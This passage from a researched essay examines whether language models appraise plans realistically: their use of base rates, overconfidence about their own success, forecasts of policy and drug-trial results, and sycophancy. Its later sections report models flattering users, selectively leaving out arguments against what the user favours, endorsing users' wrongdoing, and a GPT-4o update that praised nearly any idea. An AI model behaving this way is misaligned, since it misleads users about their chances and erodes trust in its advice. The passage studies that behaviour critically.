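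Expert opinion is a doubtful standard for such appraisals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Across 92 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the judgments the researchers felt strongly confident about, so these preferences are probably more reliable than quick opinions. Nobody had to carry out the proposals, though. In Wen and colleagues' test, a model that always agreed with the expert majority would have been right about half the time.

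Models may also be poor judges of plans they have written themselves. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's grading criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

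This matters to anyone who drafts a plan with a chatbot and then asks the same chatbot whether it will work, but it doesn't prove that the appraisal will be too optimistic. Testing that would require the model's ratings of both its own proposals and other people's, along with the results of carrying them out.

### Choosing experiments and predicting their results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one AI chip or 120 hours in total.

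At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, 24 in all, and the best attempt on each set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much.

Doing well on this test requires good judgment about which experiments are worth running, but it doesn't require a realistic view of how often they work. The problems also give unusually quick and clear feedback, since scoring a result typically takes under ten minutes. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, which made the test more like ordinary research. The efficiency of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, although with only four problems the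 drop could be due to chance. The experts didn't attempt this harder version, so 0.54 doesn't mean the model was half as good as they were.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a more useful test of the outside view. They collected 1,173 experiments from earlier runs and had models predict each one's score. The models could see the experiment's description, which gave them the details of the plan, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run, which gave them a short record of similar attempts.

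Each miss is measured against the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Suppose scores in a run usually change by two points. Predicting that the next score will equal the last one misses by about 1.2 points on average, and predicting the best score so far misses by 1.1. Even a perfect forecaster would miss by at least 0.4, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. The best models miss by around 0.8, about halfway between 1.2 and 0.4.

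Both simple rules are crude forms of the outside view, because they use the record and ignore the new experiment. The models made smaller errors, which suggests that they can use the details of a plan to improve on a record they are given. This is encouraging, because the older models Li and Rui tested largely failed to combine a description with a base rate. But because the test supplied the record, it can't show whether a model would have looked for one.

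It also measures only the size of the errors, not their direction, so a model that always predicted scores a little too high would look the same as one that missed equally often in both directions. Jaffe and Sherburn could check for optimism with the same data by averaging the signed errors, after reversing the sign for problems where a lower score is better.

Models are improving much more slowly at prediction than at choosing experiments. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while prediction error has fallen steadily by only about 0.05 a year on a scale where the last-score rule gets 0.61. If that trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap in October 2030. Better predictions are therefore unlikely to account for most of the gain in efficiency.

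The human experts were still better at recognising which results were meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A researcher who doesn't know the usual spread of results can easily mistake a lucky run for a better method.

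More thinking time changed how Opus 5.0 planned. One version had to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or the current experiment finished. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result and listed conditions for abandoning an experiment. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

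Most of this research had close precedents. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions from the models under test, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. Of the human submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% changed a part. An appraiser could have taken the outside view by looking up how such recipes and combinations usually perform.

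### Predicting one's own success

When a model carries out the plan itself, researchers can compare its forecast with its own results, as Buehler and colleagues did with their thesis students. Barkan and colleagues asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks and then had them try. Every model overestimated its chances on average. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

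Barkan and colleagues had to turn off the models' hidden reasoning for this experiment, because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its "prediction". This also prevented the models from reasoning about how often similar attempts fail. A model's training text can't include its own success rate either, since that text dates from before its release. The closest reference class the text could include is the published results of older models. If newer models are usually better, relying on those results should make a model's predictions of its own success too low, so the overconfidence probably has another source.

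In the next experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts, one at a time. The model earned $1 if it solved a programming task it had accepted and lost $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. After every accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and all its own past results stayed in the conversation.

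No model's average prediction fell to 50%, even after repeated failures. This can be reasonable, because eight results are a small sample. A model that starts at 80% and gives that belief as much weight as ten past tasks should predict 67% after four successes in eight attempts, since (8 + 4) ÷ (10 + 8) is two-thirds. But GPT-4.1's predictions barely moved, and it made almost no money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its predictions somewhat and its acceptance rate much more. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose.

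Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money without getting better at predicting which tasks it could solve. A model that accepts every contract never uses its ability to rank them. If it can solve 65% of the half it is more confident about and 35% of the rest, accepting everything earns nothing on average, while accepting only the first half earns 30 cents a contract. The model became more selective largely because it was risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence led it to turn down many more contracts. Its decisions improved more than its forecasts, which would still have misled anyone who relied on them.

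Barkan and colleagues expected forecasts to improve once a model was well into a task. They tested this on 499 multi-step software problems, asking ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that could reason at length did no better than the others and sometimes did worse. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's models may behave differently.

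The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first made their forecasts better at separating successes from failures. But their confidence also rose slowly on problems they went on to fail, and by the later steps their forecasts separated the two less well than at the start. This resembles a planner who takes each completed step as a sign that the whole project will work. Several Sonnet models became much better at telling success from failure when asked to review their submitted answers.

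These experiments test overconfidence about success, whereas the thesis students were too optimistic about time. The models could take up to 70 steps on each software problem and rarely came near the limit, so badly underestimating the work would usually not have affected a model's result. The models were also judging their own work. Buehler and colleagues' outside observers were more pessimistic than the students themselves, and a model's predictions may likewise be less optimistic for a user's project than for a task it is going to do.

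## Model predictions about policies and public projects

The base rate for a policy is usually the size of an effect rather than a rate of success. Researchers measure a programme's effect by offering it to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with everyone else. *RCTs to scale*, by DellaVigna and Linos, collects such trials for nudges, which are small changes, such as a reminder letter, that leave people free to choose. Nudges increased take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials by two of the largest American nudge units, teams that run these trials at scale.

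DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the journal and nudge-unit results to selective publication, since journals are more likely to print a trial that found a large effect. The choice of reference class can decide whether a policy looks worthwhile. If a reminder costs $1 to send, each extra person who responds costs about $11.50 based on the journal figure and about $71 based on the nudge units' figure. A language model whose training data on nudges came mainly from published papers could easily start from the inflated journal figure.

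People also tend to overestimate what programmes achieve. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Experts in a field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. In another experiment, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023), some forecasters learned that a pilot of the programme had found no effect. Their forecasts barely changed, and those who considered themselves experts were especially resistant.

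### Simulating the participants

Early tests of language models used survey experiments, in which researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 of these experiments, with 476 effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each condition, and used the difference between the simulated groups' answers as the predicted effect. These predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

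The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), found that correlations between predicted and actual effects stayed high for experiments that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. But the predicted effects were systematically too large. Correlations were also lower on 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once and had 606 effects in total, though they were still about as high as for experts' pooled forecasts. They may be lower because the treatments in a megastudy usually aim at the same outcome, so it doesn't help the predictions that some topics are easier to shift than others.

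Simulation is an inside-view method almost by design. If simulated people react to every message twice as strongly as real people do, every predicted effect will be twice as large as the real one, and no step in the procedure checks the predictions against the usual effects of such messages.

Other simulations have had the same problem. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology experiments with three models in place of the participants. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but the effects were consistently larger than in the original studies. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found that simulated participants responded in the right direction in three foreign-policy experiments, though the size of the effect could be wrong. They suggest using simulations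 to choose which treatments to test on people, which depends on ranking the treatments.

Asking a model directly for a forecast can also produce predictions that correlate highly with actual results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked models to predict the effects in one large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. These correlations don't show whether the predicted effects were the right size.

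### How a forecast can correlate well and still exaggerate

Suppose four programmes raise school attendance by 1, 2, 3 and 6 percentage points, an average of 3. The predictions of each forecaster below correlate perfectly with these results.

| Forecasts | Average error | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 and 12 (every effect doubled) | +3 points | 0.5 |
| 4, 5, 6 and 9 (3 points added to each) | +3 points | 1 |
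| −1, 1, 3 and 9 (right on average, too spread out) | 0 | 0.5 |

The slope comes from plotting results against forecasts and fitting a straight line. It measures how much the result rises, on average, when the forecast rises by one point. The first forecaster's slope is 0.5, and anyone who knew this could correct every forecast by halving it.

A slope below one means that the forecasts vary too much, so the highest ones are usually too high. But the slope alone doesn't measure optimism. The second forecaster has a slope of 1 but exaggerates every effect, and the third has a slope of 0.5 with no average error. A study needs to report both the slope and the average error.

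Imperfect knowledge also lowers the slope:

slope = correlation × (spread of results ÷ spread of forecasts)

Spread here means the standard deviation. If the correlation is 0.85 and forecasts and results have the same spread, the slope is 0.85. To raise the slope to 1, the forecaster would have to move every forecast towards the average, the correction Kahneman and Tversky recommended to the publisher.

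### Trials in the field

Field experiments test programmes on people in their ordinary lives, so they are closer to real policies than surveys are. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but were less accurate on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so many of the results may have been in the models' training data.

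Language models did badly at simulating two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports that some models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points and predicted effects that varied erratically in size and direction. Training on quantitative data could make a model reproduce the observed rates without teaching it how the campaigns had changed them. That would be little help to a health ministry, which probably knows how many people are already vaccinated and wants to know how many more a campaign would persuade.

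The most informative test had much more encouraging results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies. The models predicted each effect and a range for it, without web access. The main sample has 1,459 forecasts for 36 papers on subjects such as school phone bans and AI tutoring. The papers' results first appeared in 2026, and Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after that model's reported training cutoff.

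Vivalt measures effects in standard deviations of the outcome, so that changes in test scores and earnings can be compared. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers and had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082. The table shows the mean squared errors on the same 21 papers.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
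|---|---|
| No effect for any programme | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

All six models predicted the programmes' effects more accurately than a forecast of no effect. A model that predicted large effects for most programmes would have done worse than that forecast, so the six models' predictions must have been fairly realistic about how small effects usually are. The models did this without being given the typical effect size, though the plans may have contained clues.

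The slopes also suggest only mild exaggeration. They were 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.90 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra, so when GPT-6 Astra forecast an effect 0.10 standard deviations larger, the real effect was about 0.086 larger on average. (Vivalt's figure of 97% is sometimes easy to mistake for a correlation with the results, but it describes how closely repeated runs of the same prompt agreed.)

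These slopes depend heavily on three of the 21 papers, which supplied 611 of the 862 forecasts, because Vivalt counted every forecast equally when fitting the lines. The plans for those three papers included findings from pilot studies, which make the final result much easier to guess. The overall accuracy depends less on these papers, because each paper has equal weight in the squared errors. Without the three papers, GPT-6 Astra's error rises only to 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average of the other papers.

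The models' uncertainty estimates were also well calibrated. Their ranges were meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models they did so 75% to 83% of the time. The finance chiefs in Flyvbjerg's example also gave 80% ranges, but theirs contained the result 33% of the time.

### How much the record of similar programmes helps

The 21 unrelated papers are a crude reference class, since averaging them treats a phone ban and a tax letter as similar. Vivalt therefore also tested a narrower one, using older trials of development programmes. These trials covered 47 combinations of programme and outcome, such as unconditional cash transfers and school enrolment. For each combination, Vivalt left out one study at a time and predicted its result from the others with a meta-analysis, a weighted average that gives more precise studies more influence.

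Even this narrow class was a weak predictor. After Vivalt rescaled the older effects to match the size of those in the 21 papers, the meta-analysis had a mean squared error of 0.035, compared with about 0.040 for predicting no effect. Knowing how the same type of programme had done elsewhere therefore removed only about an eighth of the error. Cash transfers can have very different effects in different countries, and small trials give noisy results.

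GPT-6 Astra's lower error of 0.021 comes from different studies, and the gap between it and the rescaled meta-analysis could be due to chance (p = 0.12). On a larger set of 32 papers, four of the five eligible models did significantly better than the meta-analysis. If that advantage is real, the models got useful information from the details of each plan as well as the general record. Asking them to consider the relevant literature as a structured reference class did not reliably improve their forecasts.

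For social programmes, the outside view mainly helps appraisers avoid expecting a large effect. It is much less useful for predicting which of two tutoring schemes will do better, and an appraiser who ignored the details would lose a lot of accuracy.

### Clinical trials

Drug trials have clear outcomes and long public records, but "success" can mean completing the trial or showing that the drug works. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepImagine*, examined 14,451 recent Phase II and Phase III drug trials and found that just over half (50.45%) missed their main objectives. Phase II looks for early signs that a drug works, while Phase III tests it on more patients, so an appraiser would want a separate rate for each phase.

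Because the base rate is so close to 50%, a forecaster who ignores it and starts from even odds loses little accuracy. Good forecasts of whether a drug will work are therefore poor evidence that a model uses base rates. Some older models, however, predicted success too often. Yu (2024) found that GPT-4o was the best of four language models at predicting trial outcomes, but all four did poorly at identifying trials with negative outcomes.

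Trial completion is a better test, because most trials finish. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models for the chance that each of 675 Phase III cancer trials would run to completion. About 75% did, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 66% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 71% for GPT-5.5, so all four were too pessimistic on average. Neglecting the base rate could explain this, because a forecaster who starts from even odds will be too pessimistic about trials. The same starting point would make the forecaster too optimistic about start-ups, which usually fail.

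False recall may also be responsible. The models recognised many of the trials, but 30% to 53% of those they recalled as having stopped early had actually finished. Recognition also inflated their scores. On 136 trials whose outcomes became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended, the models ranked a completed trial above a stopped one in only 57% to 72% of pairs.

A forecast based on the historical record would have erred in the other direction. Among trials that started by 2015, 84% finished, so giving every later trial an 84% chance of finishing would have been about nine points too optimistic. That forecast still had a better Brier score (0.193) than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.223), which answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials.

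Zheng and colleagues propose a way to combine the record of past trials with the details of a new one. Their system starts from the result of a similar past trial, and a language model estimates how that result would change if the past trial had the new one's enrolment, then its treatment, then its measure of success. This beat asking for a prediction in one step. Averaging predictions that started from several past trials helped further, but repeating the process from a single trial did not bring the same gain. The gain from averaging therefore seems to come at least partly from using more of the reference class.

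### Infrastructure remains untested

No published study seems to have asked language models to forecast the final cost, schedule or benefits of public projects and compared the forecasts with what happened. Records for such a test exist in Flyvbjerg's overrun figures and in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), which covers 11,011 projects of 23 types. Average cost overruns in the latter ranged from about 1% for the best type to 233% for nuclear waste storage. A model would need to use the figure for the right type of project, because a general assumption that public projects overrun would be badly wrong at both ends of this range.

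Language models' success with economists' research plans may not carry over to public projects. A researcher who registers a trial has limited reason to exaggerate its likely effect, since the result will soon be public, but a promoter's business case may be part of the strategic misrepresentation that Flyvbjerg describes.

A model can't work out a plan's real cost from its details if those details were chosen to fit the budget. In Vivalt's test, longer plans tended to get more accurate forecasts. But a longer business case might just add support for a cost estimate that was too low from the start, making a model more likely to repeat it.

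## How models respond to the person whose plan it is

A founder's optimism can affect a model's appraisal even when the founder states every cost accurately. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model might have a realistic figure for how often cafés fail but leave it out because its training favoured answers that users like.

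Whether models flatter users is a separate question from whether they give users inflated probabilities. If a tenth of cafés like the one a user is planning succeed, a model that describes the plan coolly but puts its chances at 60% misleads the user, while a model that calls the plan inspiring but puts its chances at 10% does not.

A model can also mislead by choosing what to mention, even if it offers no praise and gives no wrong numbers. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked people which way they were leaning on a decision and then let them discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. A high failure rate among cafés is an argument against opening one, so a chatbot with this bias may be less likely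 to mention it to someone who hopes to open a café.

Praise and unwarranted agreement are partly separate inside models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that they correspond to different patterns of internal activity, and that researchers can change one without changing the other. A developer who removes the praise may therefore leave the agreement in place, along with any inflated probabilities.

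### From human ratings to agreeable answers

The usual explanation of sycophancy is preference training, which comes after a model has been trained on text and then on examples of good answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters favour answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

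Sharma and colleagues found such a preference in about 15,000 comparisons. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being the preferred one by about 6%. That is a small effect, but training can amplify it. In the standard mathematical treatment of preference training,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (rating odds)^(1/β)

The rating odds are the odds that raters prefer an agreeable answer to an equally good one that disagrees. β sets how strongly training penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour. Suppose raters prefer the agreeable answer 56% of the time, which is odds of 1.27, and the model starts out agreeing half the time. With β at 1, the model ends up agreeing 56% of the time. With β at 0.1, its odds of agreeing rise to 1.27 to the tenth power, or about 11, so it agrees 92% of the time.

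The same arithmetic could apply to base rates. If two appraisals of a business plan were identical except that one mentioned that most such businesses fail, and planners chose the other slightly more often, training could teach a model to leave the figure out nearly every time. Planners rate the appraisals within minutes, years before anyone knows whether the business survived. This is a plausible explanation of how a model could omit a base rate it has learned, but nobody seems to have measured how raters respond to base rates.

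Preference training may also contribute less to sycophancy than most researchers assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at every stage of training. The table averages their results over the three models.

| Behaviour | Initial training | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
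| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validating or going easy on the user in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Training on example answers produced the largest increases in sycophancy. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. One model, OLMo 3, sided with users' opinions 12 points more often after a final training stage that rewards answers a computer can check and uses no human ratings.

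These models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the commercial chatbots may have developed differently. Raters' tastes could also influence a model through the example answers, since developers often take these from chatbots that have already had preference training. None of the three tests involves giving a probability, so the results can't show at which stage a model's forecasts become too optimistic, if they do.

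*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined how a user's stated opinion overturns an otherwise correct answer. It found a small set of components, early in the model's processing, that carry the opinion before the model retrieves its answer. If the same happens with plans, a founder's optimism might keep a model from retrieving the failure rate, rather than making it withhold a rate it had already retrieved. The founder would get the same incomplete appraisal either way.

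### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The clearest case in a deployed product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI began to withdraw three days after completing the rollout. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had begun to uncritically praise virtually any idea a user had.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added, among other changes, a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

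OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. User approval had also helped to cause the problem during training.

This fits the usual explanation well and doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, since a model can acquire most of its sycophancy early and still become more sycophantic when a developer rewards approval more heavily. But the update changed several things at once, and OpenAI called its assessment an early one, so we don't know how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The episode is strong evidence of flattery, but OpenAI didn't publish the chances that the old and new versions gave to the same plans, so it is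 weak evidence about probabilities.

### How often models endorse what users do

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or proposed to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek.

| Messages | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
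|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest actions | 6,560 | no figure | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because the paper's chart labels the results for general advice as differences from the human rate of 39%. Adding the average difference of 48 points to that rate gives the 87% in the table.

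That figure covers only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For the general requests, the typical model gave about 885 of these, or 29% of its replies, so the models usually did neither. The Reddit comparison is also harsher than it looks, because Cheng and colleagues selected posts that the community had condemned. This fixes the human rate at 0% and counts any disagreement with Reddit as sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) makes the general point that models' moral judgments also differ from people's for other reasons.

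Still, 51% is a lot of disagreement, and all of it is in the poster's favour. But it doesn't measure how optimistic the models are about plans. A model can endorse a decision to leave a job and open a café whatever it thinks the café's chances are.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

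Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". In another experiment, people trusted advice less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. A founder could likewise mistake encouragement for a neutral appraisal, and a general distrust of chatbots might not prevent this.

### The same work under a different name

An experiment could separate flattery from inflated estimates by keeping a plan fixed and changing only its stated owner. One user would present the plan as their own and hope to hear that it will work, another would present it as a rival's, and both would ask for a probability. No published study seems to have done this with business plans. In OptimismBench, making the scenario about "you" or a close friend barely changed the scores, but no user had anything at stake.

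The closest experiments test feedback on writing and ideas. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) has a model comment on a poem three times: with no opinion from the user, after the user says "I really like the poem", and after the user expresses dislike. A completely sycophantic model would always give more positive feedback than in the neutral case when the user likes the poem, and never when the user dislikes it. Preference training increased sycophancy, as did generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted rating. Adding a sycophancy penalty to the rating reduced the behaviour.

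*Syco-bench* comes closer to the founder's situation, because one of its four tests credits the same idea either to the user or to someone else. It found that models differ substantially, so one chatbot's result is a poor guide to another's.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models reviewed identical research proposals labelled as written either by the model itself or by another author. The "self" label raised the scores for novelty, excitement and overall quality but lowered the score for feasibility, a drop that the overall score alone would have hidden. The actual author made no significant difference. Changing the stated author can therefore make a model more enthusiastic about a plan and less confident that it can be carried out. Because the label named the model, not the user, this result doesn't show models flattering the person whose plan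 it is.

Author labels can strongly affect a model's judgments even when there is nobody to please. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared judgments of literary passages labelled as human or AI writing. People favoured the "human" label by a Cohen's h of 0.28, equivalent to a shift from 43% to 57% in how often they preferred a passage. For 13 models, the effect ranged from 0.40 to 1.50, or about 20 to 68 percentage points around an even split. The University of Zurich reports that models agreed less with the same text when the prompt named a Chinese author. On topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, agreement fell by as much as 75% for DeepSeek, itself a Chinese model. A fair test of sycophancy therefore has to describe the author identically each time and change only the author's connection to the user.

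How users present their views also matters. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' finding that models defer more to an opinion stated in the first person than to the same opinion attributed to a third party, whether or not the user claims expertise. A chatbot's memory of its user may increase sycophancy further. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a stored profile of the user raised its rate of overly affirmative answers by 45%. Most tests of plan appraisal use a fresh conversation with an anonymous user, so they probably understate the sycophancy a regular user would encounter.

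Even if a model gave the user's own plan a higher probability, that would not prove sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's opinion can be valid evidence, so a model that responds to it may be updating rationally. But the model can still update too far. Suppose 95% of founders who later succeed say they are confident, and so do 90% of those who later fail. Hearing that a founder is confident should then multiply the odds of success by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises a 10% chance to about 10.5%. A model that raises it to 25% is giving the founder's confidence as much weight as the signed contract in the earlier example.

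### What happens to people who take the advice

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives saw recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and forecast the price one month ahead. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, the other half talked to their peers, and everyone could revise their forecasts. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while the peer group became more cautious and made better forecasts.

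The study, published in *Harvard Business Review*, is the most direct evidence that consulting a chatbot can raise people's forecasts. The loss of accuracy is harder to generalise, because every forecast was about Nvidia, and the more optimistic group would have been more accurate if the company's shares had risen enough. The experiment also does not show that flattery was responsible. The executives were not asking about their own plans, and ChatGPT might have made an ordinary forecasting error by extending Nvidia's past rise into the future.

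Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. The published version of the study found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. The adviser made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, but it may have improved the performance of those that had been doing well by more than 15%.

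The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose different suggestions to carry out. Sycophancy therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between them, since flattering both groups equally would not by itself produce one. A list of plausible suggestions is most useful to someone who can already tell which ones tend to work. Struggling owners might have benefited from knowing how often each suggestion had worked for similar shops, though the experiment didn't test this.

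Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more reassuring. Their 1,500 participants worked on 30 types of decision, such as investing, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. Some used an ordinary chatbot, some used one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some used none. With the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot, and their accuracy on questions with a correct answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people less close together, but they still ended up no further apart than those without a chatbot.

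This is better evidence on whether people should consult a chatbot at all than Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which compared an approving model with a disapproving one and had no group without AI. But the participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier, and a founder who has spent a year on a plan may be harder to sway. The measure is also the gap between people leaning in opposite directions, which would not change if a chatbot made everyone equally more optimistic. The convergence across the 30 tasks is therefore compatible with the rise in optimism among the executives.

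The two studies' results also seem to conflict on whether users want sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the approving model, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results can be true if people like roughly the amount of approval that chatbots now give. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average, and that sycophancy was not increasing over time. Developers may then have little commercial reason to make models either more or less sycophantic.

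Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn to expect sycophancy and discount it, and people who used AI at least weekly did converge more. Discounting works for praise and would work for a probability that was always 20 points too high. It helps much less when the appraisal leaves out the failure rate, because a user who doesn't already know that rate can't work it out by trusting the rest of the answer less.

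## Prompts that ask for base rates or imagine failure

A user who suspects that an appraisal has left out the failure rate can ask for it, or ask the model to imagine that the plan has failed. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of whether such requests make forecasts more accurate, compared 38 prompts on 100 questions about future events.

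### What the prompts ask for

The control prompt asks only for a probability between 0% and 100%. The other 37 prompts change or add to it, and several request an outside view. "Base rate first" asks how often similar events have happened, before any details of the case, and then has the model adjust that figure for the circumstances. A shorter version asks, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?"

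Another prompt asks for several reference classes. The model estimates the probability in each and averages the estimates, giving more weight to the classes that are most informative about the case. This is sensible because any plan belongs to many classes, but the model still has to choose the classes and the weights.

Klein's premortem has teams imagine only failure, which lowers their confidence. The premortem prompt instead has the model imagine that a year has passed and the event has definitely happened, then that it definitely hasn't, and explain each outcome before giving a forecast. There is no particular reason to expect this version to lower confidence, because it gives success and failure equal attention.

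### One plan under three prompts

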